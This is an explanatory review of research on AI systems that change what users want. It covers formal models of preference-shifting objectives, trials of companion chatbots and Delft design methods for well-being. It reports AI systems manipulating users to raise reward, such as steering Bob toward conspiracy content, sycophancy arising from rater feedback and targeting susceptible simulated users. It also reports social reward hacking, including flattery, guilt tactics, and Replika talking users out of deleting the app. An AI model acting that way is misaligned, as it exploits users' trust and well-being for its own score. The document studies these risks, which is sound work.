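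Carroll and colleagues regard this as a bad outcome, but acknowledge that readers may object to such judgments. Someone who prioritizes desires about their life as a whole could side with the ambitious Derek, who wanted to write poetry whether or not he enjoyed it. But the unhappy Derek has a strong reply, because he knows what that life is like.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table below, $R_\theta(t)$ is the score that reward function θ gives to step *t*, and $\pi_0$ is the policy of doing nothing. The last two columns show the best policy for Bob, starting in his natural state with a horizon of more than two steps, and for Derek.

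| Objective | What the system maximizes | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | Influence | Do nothing |
| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | Influence | Encourage until the last step |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | Do nothing | Encourage |
| Natural shifts reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_0)\, R_\theta(t)$ | Do nothing | Encourage |
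| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, with preferences evolving exactly as under $\pi_0$ | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$ for the present step only | Do nothing | Encourage |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ for one chosen θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single sum; every θ must find the policy at least as good as $\pi_0$ | Do nothing | Do nothing |

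The argument for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment should judge it. Real-time reward protects Derek from years of misery, but it leads the system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Initial reward keeps the system from doing that to Bob but doesn't protect Derek.

Final reward relies on hindsight, since people often understand their lives better when they look back. It also gives a system the most freedom to manipulate, because the preferences of earlier selves don't count. With Bob, the system gains from influence even over a single step, because he looks back and scores the step at 100 if it influenced him and at 10 if it didn't. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary preference training to this objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. They see sycophancy as one possible result. The long-term scores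 that Anderson and colleagues propose have the same weakness, because they also rely on hindsight.

Natural shifts reward uses the preferences that people would have developed without the system. This leaves room for people to grow, and natural Bob is safe. But Derek would have stayed ambitious on his own, so the objective still uses the ambitious Derek's scores, and the assistant pushes him into poetry. The objective also does not reward helping people develop better preferences than they would have developed alone, which is much of what a good teacher does.

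Under constrained real-time reward, the system may maximize real-time reward only through policies that let the person's preferences develop as they would have without the system. This rules out all influence on preferences, including the teacher's. In most of the examples, the only policy left is to do nothing.

Under myopic reward, the system considers only the present step, so it can't plan to change someone for the sake of later reward. It may still change them by accident, as it does when it encourages Derek. It will also be worse at tasks that require planning.

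Under privileged reward, the developer chooses one reward function as the correct one, perhaps the one the person would have if they were fully informed and calm. Many informed-desire and objective list theorists could accept some version of this. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with the results if the developer chooses well, but they doubt that anyone can do so for every situation an assistant will face. The assistant can also push people away from the self whose reward function it serves. If the developer privileges the ambitious Derek's reward function, for example, the assistant turns him into the unhappy Derek.

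Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow influence that is clearly good for the person. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which a policy has if every reachable self considers it at least as good as inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(t)\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(t)\Big] \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

The system then excludes any unambiguously desirable policy if another such policy is better for at least one self and worse for none. Suppose Taylor is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The cook Taylor might become would prefer cooking, and the teacher would prefer teaching, but all of Taylor's selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. This objective doesn't need to compare one self's numbers with another's, because it considers only whether each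 self would prefer the policy to inaction.

The drawback of this test is that every self can veto a policy. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana rates being left alone at 10 and the nudge at −100. Energized Diana, as she would be after exercising, rates being left alone at −100 and the nudge at 100. Tired Diana's rating rules out the nudge, so the trainer has to leave her alone. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers consider whether to build a system at all when inaction is the only policy that passes the test.

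Diana's numbers are identical to Bob's, so any objective that depends only on these numbers must treat the two alike. Yet many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has a correct answer, the structure of the model may not be enough to identify it.

One could object that the model leaves out too much, such as the fact that Bob's new preferences rest on false beliefs and Diana's don't. Carroll and colleagues mention that a developer could score outcomes as people would if their beliefs were correct, which would probably distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. This scoring would help less with Derek, who wants to write poetry even if it makes him unhappy and may not be mistaken about anything. Carroll and colleagues accept that their description is incomplete, but doubt that developers could collect every relevant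 fact from real users.

### Why changing the horizon is not enough

A system that plans only a short way ahead seems less likely to change people for the sake of later reward. To test this idea, Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences someone if, compared with inaction, it changes the probabilities of the ways their cognitive state could develop. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person.

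Their Theorem 1 covers a simplified world with two possible reward functions and no chance events, in which the system can move the person from the first reward function to the second but never back. If some policy earns a higher average real-time reward per step after the change than any policy could without it, then every policy that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough horizon will change the person. Any reward lost in making the change is limited, while the gain repeats at every step. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he recovers when the content stops, but the same reasoning explains why influencing him earns more real-time reward from the third step.

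This suggests using short horizons, which also rule out any influence that takes longer than the system can plan for. But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and makes users disillusioned with the recommendations later, and a system with a one-step horizon optimizes only for the click. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon could allow a recommender to discover ways of making users addicted, which take more time to work.

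In one constructed example, the incentive to influence a person changes irregularly with the planning horizon. Leaving the person alone earns 1 point at every step. Influencing them loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, with the reward falling by 1 at each later step and eventually becoming negative. Over five steps, influence earns a total of 4 points and inaction earns 5. Over six, the totals are 10 and 6. Influence remains the better choice up to 15 steps, but over 16 it earns 15 and inaction earns 16. A developer who tested only very short and very long horizons would find no incentive to influence anyone.

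Developers may not know what horizon a system has. A recommender may choose one video at a time, but if it chooses the video with the longest predicted viewing session, its choice already reflects what happens later in the session. Carroll and colleagues argue that such a system will eventually behave like one that plans ahead if its predictions are accurate enough and the company keeps retraining it on new data.

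### Choosing for changing selves

Carroll and colleagues adapted Derek's case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit considered whether people could evaluate their lives timelessly, without favouring any one moment. He concluded that they could not in practice, because people make every judgment at a particular moment. Carroll and colleagues face a version of this problem because their assistant is supposed to serve a whole life. They find that Parfit's "present-aim theory", on which people should act on the aims they have now, roughly matches initial reward.

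Some philosophers have concluded that there is no rational way to make the biggest decisions. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that when a decision will change who someone is, it also changes the basis on which they would judge it. Richard Pettigrew, who had long considered whether to adopt a child, offers a way to decide in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. His current values might favour remaining child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour having become one. He proposes treating himself as a collective of past, present and future selves and choosing by a weighted average of what they value.

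A simplified version of Bob's case shows how much the result depends on the weights. If influenced Bob has weight *w* and natural Bob has weight 1 − *w*, then showing conspiracy content scores 200*w* − 100 per step and doing nothing scores 10 − 110*w*. Showing the content scores higher if *w* is above about 0.35. A developer who wants to protect Bob has to keep *w* below that threshold, and one who wants to nudge Diana has to give her energized self a weight above it. Like real-time reward, averaging also requires the two selves' rewards to be on the same scale.

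Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's approach is significant progress, but they object that people who reassess the weights at every decision may make plans that they later abandon. The weights may also be hard to separate from the values. For example, Natural Bob's −100 for being shown conspiracy theories applies even when he would enjoy them, so it already reflects how little he cares about the wishes of the man he would become.

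Pettigrew wrote about a person deciding for himself, who can set his own weights and has to live with them. When an AI system chooses for its users, a company may set the weights, and so decide how much users' present wishes count against those of future selves they may never want to become. In later work on nudges, which Carroll and colleagues discuss, Pettigrew proposes a stricter rule for outside decision-makers. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had suggested that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it made them better off. Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge could produce that judgment, so he requires people's approval both before and after. ParetoUD extends his rule to long series of actions. Alice's first request shows why the earlier approval matters, because at that point she would have refused to let anyone talk her out of caring about her health.

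### What the examples can prove

The numbers in these examples were chosen because they seemed plausible, not measured, and the results can depend on them. If influenced Bob gave conspiracy content a score of 5 instead of 100, influencing him would never increase total real-time reward, however long the horizon. One example is enough to refute the claim that an objective is always safe, but it can't show how often the objective fails with real people.

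Carroll and colleagues examine eight objectives and say only that a straightforward solution may not exist. They do not prove that every possible objective must fail. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it. They also point out that societies make collective decisions despite mathematical results showing that no voting rule is perfect.

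The model assumes that the system knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how each action would change them. Carroll and colleagues say this strengthens their conclusion, since the question of whose preferences count remains even with perfect information. They are right about the ethical question, but whether products on the market manipulate people this way is an empirical one, because a real system may never discover which kinds of influence increase its reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed that this discovery is possible with simulated users, when a model learned to target the susceptible ones to get a thumbs-up. The comparison with preference training is also loose, because the raters are often not the people who will use the product.

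Inaction can be hard to define as well. A social media feed has to show something, and each ranking may affect people differently. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. Because they measure influence against inaction, a company could make its system look harmless by choosing a convenient default.

The most important thing the model leaves out may be that people care about how their preferences change. Alice might not mind becoming relaxed about food because a doctor reassured her, but she might object strongly if an assistant soothed her to raise its own score. Her reward functions score situations and actions, so they can express this preference only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future versions could let people score the change from one set of preferences to another.

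## Trials of companion-like AI and its effects on users

Carroll and colleagues could write down every preference Alice or Bob might develop. Researchers who study real people first have to find out whether an AI system changes what those people want, and then whether the change is good for them. Several groups have tried this, mostly by having people talk to a chatbot every day for weeks.

### Socioaffective alignment

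*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a relationship with an AI can change both what a person wants and how they judge the AI. Suppose a man starts using a chatbot to practise Spanish. Three months later, he mostly wants to tell it about his day. He has also grown fond of it, so his feedback on a dull lesson is kinder than it would have been in the first week. Socioaffective alignment means aligning a system with a person's goals while taking this mutual influence into account.

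This depends on the user perceiving a relationship, even if the chatbot feels nothing. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built a simple rule-based chatbot called ELIZA in the 1960s, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Kirk and colleagues expect the perception to strengthen as systems remember their users and do more tasks for them, because such systems are harder to replace.

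Kirk and colleagues also describe a risk they call social reward hacking. In AI safety, reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designer didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more to clean up. In social reward hacking, a system uses social cues to gain short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term psychological well-being. For example, a system might flatter users or try to talk them out of deleting an app, as chatbots on the companion app Replika have done. The researchers think the risk may be most worrying when nobody intends it, because it is then harder to notice.

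Much of the debate about whose values AI should follow concerns conflicts between people. Kirk and colleagues identify three dilemmas that arise within one person and link each to a need that the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci consider basic.

The first conflict is between a person's present and future selves, and involves the need for competence. If a user has to write an email in Spanish, the chatbot could write it for him or make him try first. Having the chatbot write it would save him an hour, but trying would teach him more. Kirk and colleagues think this kind of deliberate friction can be appropriate, as can persuasion by evidence and argument if the user wants it.

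The second concerns autonomy. People take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so a chatbot has more influence over the choices of a user who is fond of it. If the man moves to Madrid after months of encouragement from the chatbot, it may be hard to tell how far the decision was his own. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still struggle to distinguish legitimate changes in preference from undue influence.

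The third dilemma is about relatedness, the need to belong and feel connected. A chatbot can comfort a lonely person, but someone who gets used to company that never disagrees may find it harder to compromise with other people. Loneliness also tends to precede stronger attachment to AI, so the two could reinforce each other.

The three needs work like a short objective list because they stay the same while a person's wants change. Kirk and colleagues can therefore use them to criticize such changes, although a desire theorist could ask why these needs should matter more than what the person now wants. Kirk and colleagues leave it to experiments to determine whether chatbots have these effects.

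### Adjusting how friendly a model is

To isolate the effect of companion-like behaviour, researchers need versions of one model that differ in relationship-seeking behaviour. Written instructions proved unreliable for producing them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that instructed models drifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking when simulated users asked them to "act more like a tool" or like a close friend.

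The researchers therefore changed the model from the inside. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers. From about 16,000 pairs of friendly and reserved replies, the researchers learned a steering vector, a list of numbers to add to those at one layer:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here *h* is the model's original representation, *v* is the steering vector, and λ sets its strength. At λ = 1 the model jokes, expresses emotions and shows personal interest in the user. At λ = −1 it is cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaves as usual. The model was Llama-3.1-70B, much smaller than the leading commercial systems. The researchers also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the median model from 2025 was about as friendly as theirs at λ = 0.28.

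The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its friendliness. In one test, the rate of sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, though the trials used a narrower range of λ. Some of the effects described below may therefore come from flattery.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ from −1 to 1. They also randomized whether people discussed their emotional lives or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the trials are less reliable than comparisons within each.

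### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the drive to seek more. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep playing a game he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues measured liking after every conversation, and measured wanting partly by asking people each week how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. The table compares all the friendly versions (λ above 0) with all the reserved ones (λ below 0).

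| Outcome | Friendly minus reserved |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Helpfulness, average over the month | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
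| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The friendly versions became less engaging by 0.17 points per session, while the reserved ones became more engaging by 0.19. The reserved versions therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the narrowing of the gap between them. A developer who compared the versions after one conversation would overestimate how much people prefer friendliness and miss their growing engagement with the reserved versions.

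Wanting, by contrast, increased. Sadness at the end of the week rose in every group, and faster with friendlier models. The rise came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the trial ending. Novelty fades in good friendships too, but friends usually come to understand each other better. In this trial, people felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the friendlier models.

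Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers also let them spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the model. After a month, 44% did so, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single session. But people were no more likely overall to say goodbye to the friendly versions than to the reserved ones, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest model. The choice seems to reflect more than affection, and about 16% of those who said goodbye felt worse afterwards.

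Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek companionship all peaked when friendliness was set around λ = 0.5. They were lower at λ = 1, where people may have found the displays of emotion excessive. Many commercial models are already fairly close to the peak.

Averages could hide a minority who were becoming dependent, so Kirk and colleagues grouped people by whether their liking and wanting of the model rose or fell. Both rose for 45% of people and fell for 18%, while 14% liked the model more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence forming. They estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly model instead of a reserved one, one more person would show this pattern. That is roughly 25% of people with friendly models and 21% with reserved ones. The pattern is based on questionnaire answers and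 is not a clinical diagnosis.

Four weeks of friendliness from the AI made no measurable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. People who talked about their emotional lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. Compared with people who had only one session, however, the emotional group did no worse and the policy group did slightly better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have kept people from a benefit they could have had elsewhere, without harming them directly. This is plausible, since personal advice had no lasting benefit in the British trial either, but it relies on a comparison between trials, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

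The friendly versions also changed how people thought about AI. People placed them 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and became more inclined to believe that AI systems in general are conscious. This supports the claim that a relationship changes how people judge a system as well as what they want from it. The memory results support the theory less. People clearly noticed when the model remembered them, but memory mostly made no difference to how much they liked it or to their health.

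### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another month-long trial, run by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to talk about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked.

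On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but spent less time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to chatbot use. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

Random assignment does allow comparisons between the groups. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. The text version showed empathy in 47% of its messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one, and text users revealed more about themselves. Typing may therefore have felt more like talking to a companion in this trial, so the result does not necessarily contradict Kirk and colleagues, even though a voice is more human-like than text.

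The results on conversation topics are harder to reconcile. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but reduced dependence compared with open-ended ones, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations increased reliance compared with political ones. The studies differ in their comparison groups and questions. Kirk and colleagues counted people as more reliant if they wished they could discuss their problems with the model or had acted on its advice, and both come more naturally after a talk about one's career than after a debate about policy.

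The trial's best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less social, more dependent and more likely to use it compulsively. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't rule out that someone who lost a friend in the second week became lonelier and used ChatGPT more as a result. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with an AI companion.

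### Temporary relief from loneliness

Companion chatbots seem to comfort people in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies that measured how lonely people felt before and after different activities. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People underestimated how much it would help. In a week-long study, the companion reduced loneliness consistently, and a further study suggested that this was mainly because people felt heard.

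In the Harvard Gazette podcast episode *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, De Freitas explained that the relief from loneliness is temporary. People feel better after each conversation but start the next day no less lonely than they started the first. He still considers this worth celebrating, particularly because the loneliest people benefit most. Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, replied that relief that wears off overnight suggests an addictive technology, often sold by companies that gain when people come back.

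Epstein's inference is too quick, because people also have to repeat a good meal. Evidence of addiction must show that people want more of something while getting less from it. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found a mild version of this pattern in some people. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial that points the other way. Its researchers assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle every day. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants and lasted 21 days, and the word games were more habit-forming than Replika four weeks later.

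Comparing a companion with other things a lonely person could do for weeks is a better test of its value. Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another first-year student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students who text a classmate may also make a friend. These findings are compatible with De Freitas's results, since students could have felt better after every chat with the AI and still been as lonely after two weeks as they were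 at the start.

Studies without random assignment cover longer periods, but they make it harder to separate cause from effect. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but the researchers found no significant effect of chatbot use on later feelings of connection. The evidence is therefore stronger that loneliness leads people to chatbots than that chatbots make them lonely.

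Replika users expressed more loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in Reddit posts than comparison groups did, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. The underlying paper, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), compares how the groups' posts changed over time and finds no systematic difference in their trends before Replika use, so long-standing differences between the groups are a less likely explanation. But in interviews, users often said they had turned to a companion during grief or after a breakup, which could explain both why they started using Replika and why their posts became sadder.

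### Two weeks without AI assistants

Fang and colleagues' trial had no group that went without a chatbot. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) created such a group by paying people to stop using AI assistants, as Allcott and colleagues had done with Facebook. Between May and July 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to stop for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked whether people had used ChatGPT on other devices. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity rather than companionship.

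People who stopped using AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the control group. They also met people in person more often and felt more supported, but the time they spent working did not differ significantly. Their mood and broader psychological well-being did not change measurably. Two weeks after the trial, when they could use AI again, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely. They also reported feeling more competent and autonomous, although these differences had not been significant when the break ended.

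About 8% of the group's written answers described turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Others mentioned having fewer distractions. The effect was larger for people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but did not depend on how much time they spent on it each day. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may become more ingrained in people's routines over the years.

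The effects are small, and participants knew they had given up AI, so some may have made an effort to be sociable or expected to feel better. Only 74% of the control group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the people who stopped for two weeks. If the control participants who dropped out were less lonely than those who stayed, the benefit of stopping would look larger than it was. The researchers found similar results after adjusting for dropout, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured. The sample also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and those who depend on it most may have refused.

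### What to measure and whom to ask

The trials make it harder to choose a fixed objective. A developer who maximized engagement after one conversation would pick a friendly model. Measuring after four weeks would not change that choice, because the friendly versions were still 4 points ahead. People who had used them also wanted more companionship. An objective based on mental health would not reward this extra attachment, but in this trial it would not have penalized it either. Long-term measures like those Anderson and colleagues propose may therefore often fail to distinguish between models that have quite different effects on what people want.

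Wanting more of something that does no measurable harm isn't obviously bad. A hedonist could point to the small improvement in mood after each conversation and recommend the friendly model. A simple desire theorist could add that people got something they had come to want, although Parfit's drug example counts against that answer. The strongest reason for concern is that people might be giving up contact with others. Zhao and colleagues found that people had more of this contact when they stopped using AI, and someone who values relationships for their own sake will count that as a benefit even if mood stays the same.

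Letting users revise the objective has a related problem, because the system can influence the revision. People assigned to friendly and reserved models had similar intentions to seek AI companionship before the trial, but afterwards the intentions of those given friendly models were higher. If each group voted on how its chatbot should behave, the users of friendly models would probably ask for more companionship, and the developer would see this as support for the design that had produced the request. A reserved model also affects what people want, so the other group's vote would not be neutral either.

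Random assignment partly solves this problem. Because the groups started out alike, the difference in their later wishes is probably due to the models. A company that gives everyone the same version can't make this comparison. The comparison shows only the average effect, so a company that makes it still can't tell whether a particular user changed their mind for reasons of their own. It could also ask users again after a break, when they have recently lived both with and without the system. Their answers would be better informed, although the break would have influenced them too.

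An audit summarized in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found that five of six major companion apps used tactics such as guilt and fear of missing out when users said goodbye, and that these tactics increased engagement. A company could remove such messages, but Zhao and colleagues describe an effect that is much harder to write a rule against. A woman who asks ChatGPT for a recipe gets a good one and is right to be satisfied with it, but she may also have missed a phone call with her mother. Neither she nor OpenAI intended this, and her rating of the recipe will not reflect it.

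## Design methods that let users help define well-being

A developer could find out about the missed phone call by asking the woman what has changed since she began using ChatGPT. Her answer might also show that the developer was measuring the wrong thing. Willem van der Maden, Derek Lomas and Paul Hekkert, design researchers at Delft University of Technology, have tried to make such conversations a regular part of designing AI systems. They first ran a large well-being survey at their university during the COVID-19 pandemic, then developed a method for other designers.

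### Changing the setting on a thermostat

The researchers start from cybernetics, a field that emerged in the 1940s and studies how people, machines and organizations use feedback to steer themselves. A thermostat is a simple example. If it is set to 20°C and the room is at 17°C, a sensor measures the temperature, a controller compares it with the setting, and a switch turns the heater on until the room reaches 20°C.

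If someone sets a thermostat to 20°C but the room stays at 17°C, they need a better heater. If the room reaches 20°C and they still feel cold, the heater works and they need to change the setting. They may also discover a draught under the door, which the thermostat can't detect because it measures only temperature. Replacing the heater helps the system reach its goal, while changing the setting or deciding that draughts matter too corrects the goal itself.

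*Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of correction in AI designed for well-being. The system has to get closer to its objective, and people have to keep checking whether the objective still suits everyone it affects. The full loop is to sense, compare, act and revise the goal. Software can repeat the first three steps very quickly by itself, but revising the goal is slower because someone has to notice what the sensor misses.

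### Eight surveys at Delft

*A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* (Van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2023) describes a survey called My Wellness Check. Early in 2020, the university administration at Delft asked the researchers how it could support the well-being of students and staff, who were at home under lockdown. The resulting survey ran eight times between June 2020 and November 2021, five times for students and three times for staff.

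The researchers wanted answers the university could act on. An administrator who learns that students average 21 on a standard life satisfaction scale still doesn't know what to fix. Standard scales also don't cover Wi-Fi or desks, which mattered a great deal once people were working in their bedrooms.

The researchers drafted the questions from several theories of well-being and existing questionnaires. Managers at various levels commented on the drafts. The team also interviewed about 15 students and 7 staff, and watched over video as about 40 students completed a draft and commented aloud. After each round, respondents could criticize the survey. Students and staff therefore influenced the questions as advisers, while the researchers wrote the survey and the university's leaders helped set its priorities.

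Some questions changed with circumstances. In November 2021, for example, the survey stopped asking students to rate studying at home and asked about studying on campus instead. Other questions stayed the same, and the table shows some of the students' answers.

| | June 2020 | Autumn 2020 | March 2021 | June 2021 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
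| Mood (0 to 10) | 6.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Often feel lonely | 31% | 40% | 42% | 36% | 36% |
| Feel they belong at the university | 57% | 41% | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| Generally optimistic about the future | 61% | 56% | 51% | 53% | 36% |
| Completed surveys | 2,604 | 2,841 | 2,221 | 1,719 | 1,492 |

After each round, the researchers held an online workshop for 20 to 40 people, including student council members, psychologists, deans and the vice-rector. Each participant first read several hundred written answers, looking for needs and ideas. The groups then discussed how urgent and "doable" the ideas were, and the researchers passed the resulting lists to the university's leaders.

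People's home working environment strongly predicted their well-being, so the university paid for ergonomic chairs and desks. It also issued guidance on the tone of official emails after many students said they would appreciate more human communication, such as a dean writing to ask how they were doing. PhD students who had started during the pandemic missed meeting people by chance, so a "speed dating" programme paired them at random on Zoom. The researchers also collected daily routines that students said worked for them, and student associations shared these on social media.

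### What the surveys achieved

Van der Maden and colleagues don't claim that any of this made people better off. They often couldn't tell what people had done in response to the results, and nobody tested the effect of any action statistically. Students' life satisfaction rose between March and November 2021, but they had also begun to return to campus.

The researchers compare the university to a thermostat. Low scores motivated people to act, and when well-being returned to a range "deemed 'normal'", the university could return to its usual operations. The table gives some reason to doubt that this was the right time to stop acting. By November 2021, life satisfaction had regained most of what it had lost, but students' sense of belonging and their optimism were at their lowest. A university that tracked only life satisfaction would have missed both declines. The figures are only a rough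 guide to how any one student's life had changed, because the survey was anonymous and different students answered each time.

The team tested the questionnaire itself in June 2021, randomly giving My Wellness Check to three-quarters of 2,062 students and splitting the rest between two established questionnaires, one on mental well-being and one designed for college students. All the students first rated their life satisfaction. Answers to My Wellness Check accounted for 75% of the variation in those ratings, compared with 51% and 42% for the established questionnaires. Students also liked it more, rating it 6.9 compared with 6.2 and 5.9, although it took about two minutes longer and they found it more exhausting.

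The Delft survey had an advantage in this comparison because it had many more items and the researchers had used earlier rounds to find out which items predicted life satisfaction. When they counted only its checkbox items, the figure fell to 53%, barely above the better of the two established questionnaires. The survey was designed to improve decisions, but the experiment didn't test whether it did.

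My Wellness Check involved little that most people would call AI, since people interpreted the answers and decided what to do. The researchers reply that people can carry out an algorithm too, as teachers do when they let students move on only after passing a test. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but the reliance on people limits what the case shows about software, because a learning system is much more likely than a committee to stumble on a way of raising scores without helping anyone.

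### The Positive AI method

*Developing and evaluating a design method for positive artificial intelligence* (van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2024) presents the approach that the researchers refined in five master's-level design courses. The article opens with someone who is still watching a streaming service at 3 a.m. and regrets it. Designers at the service might want to help.

The designers begin by working out what well-being means in this setting, a phase called contextualizing. They read the research, list the parts of the service that might matter, such as autoplay and recommendations, and interview viewers. From this they form hypotheses, for instance that autoplay makes people sleep less and that watching together strengthens friendships. Because they can't pursue everything, the article advises starting where the evidence suggests they can do the most for flourishing and cause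 the least suffering. It takes this rule from the writer Sam Harris and acknowledges that other approaches, such as care ethics, would probably lead designers to start somewhere else.

Next they make the hypotheses measurable, a step called operationalizing. They combine a validated general measure, such as a life satisfaction score, with local indicators, such as the number of nights viewers stayed up later than planned. The general measure helps show whether people's lives are improving, and the local ones help identify what to change. They can then use a larger survey to check whether what a few interviewees said is true of viewers in general.

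In the design phase, the team can change the algorithm, the interface or the wider experience. It might recommend shorter programmes late at night, display a message saying "You're all caught up", or help friends start a watch club. Engineers then build the changes and test them with users, while the designers check that they still serve the original purpose. The article recommends introducing changes slowly, so the team can tell which ones affected well-being.

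In the last phase, the team repeats the process. If viewers are still losing sleep, the team tries a different change to autoplay. But it might learn from interviews that many of the people watching at 3 a.m. are nurses who have just finished a shift and will sleep until noon. The team would then have to replace its indicator, because late viewing was never a problem for these nurses.

### Three student projects and seventeen experts

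The method's creators also evaluated it. They regularly coached three design students, who each completed one pass through the method. One student designed MiHue, a dating app that highlights both what is distinctive about people and what they have in common. She took the ideas of autonomy and connection to others from the research literature, then tested and expanded her ideas in a workshop with potential users. Another designed FoodVibe, which suggests recipes to encourage mindful eating and shared meals. The third proposed Explore More, a Spotify feature that guides listeners through unfamiliar genres to encourage personal growth.

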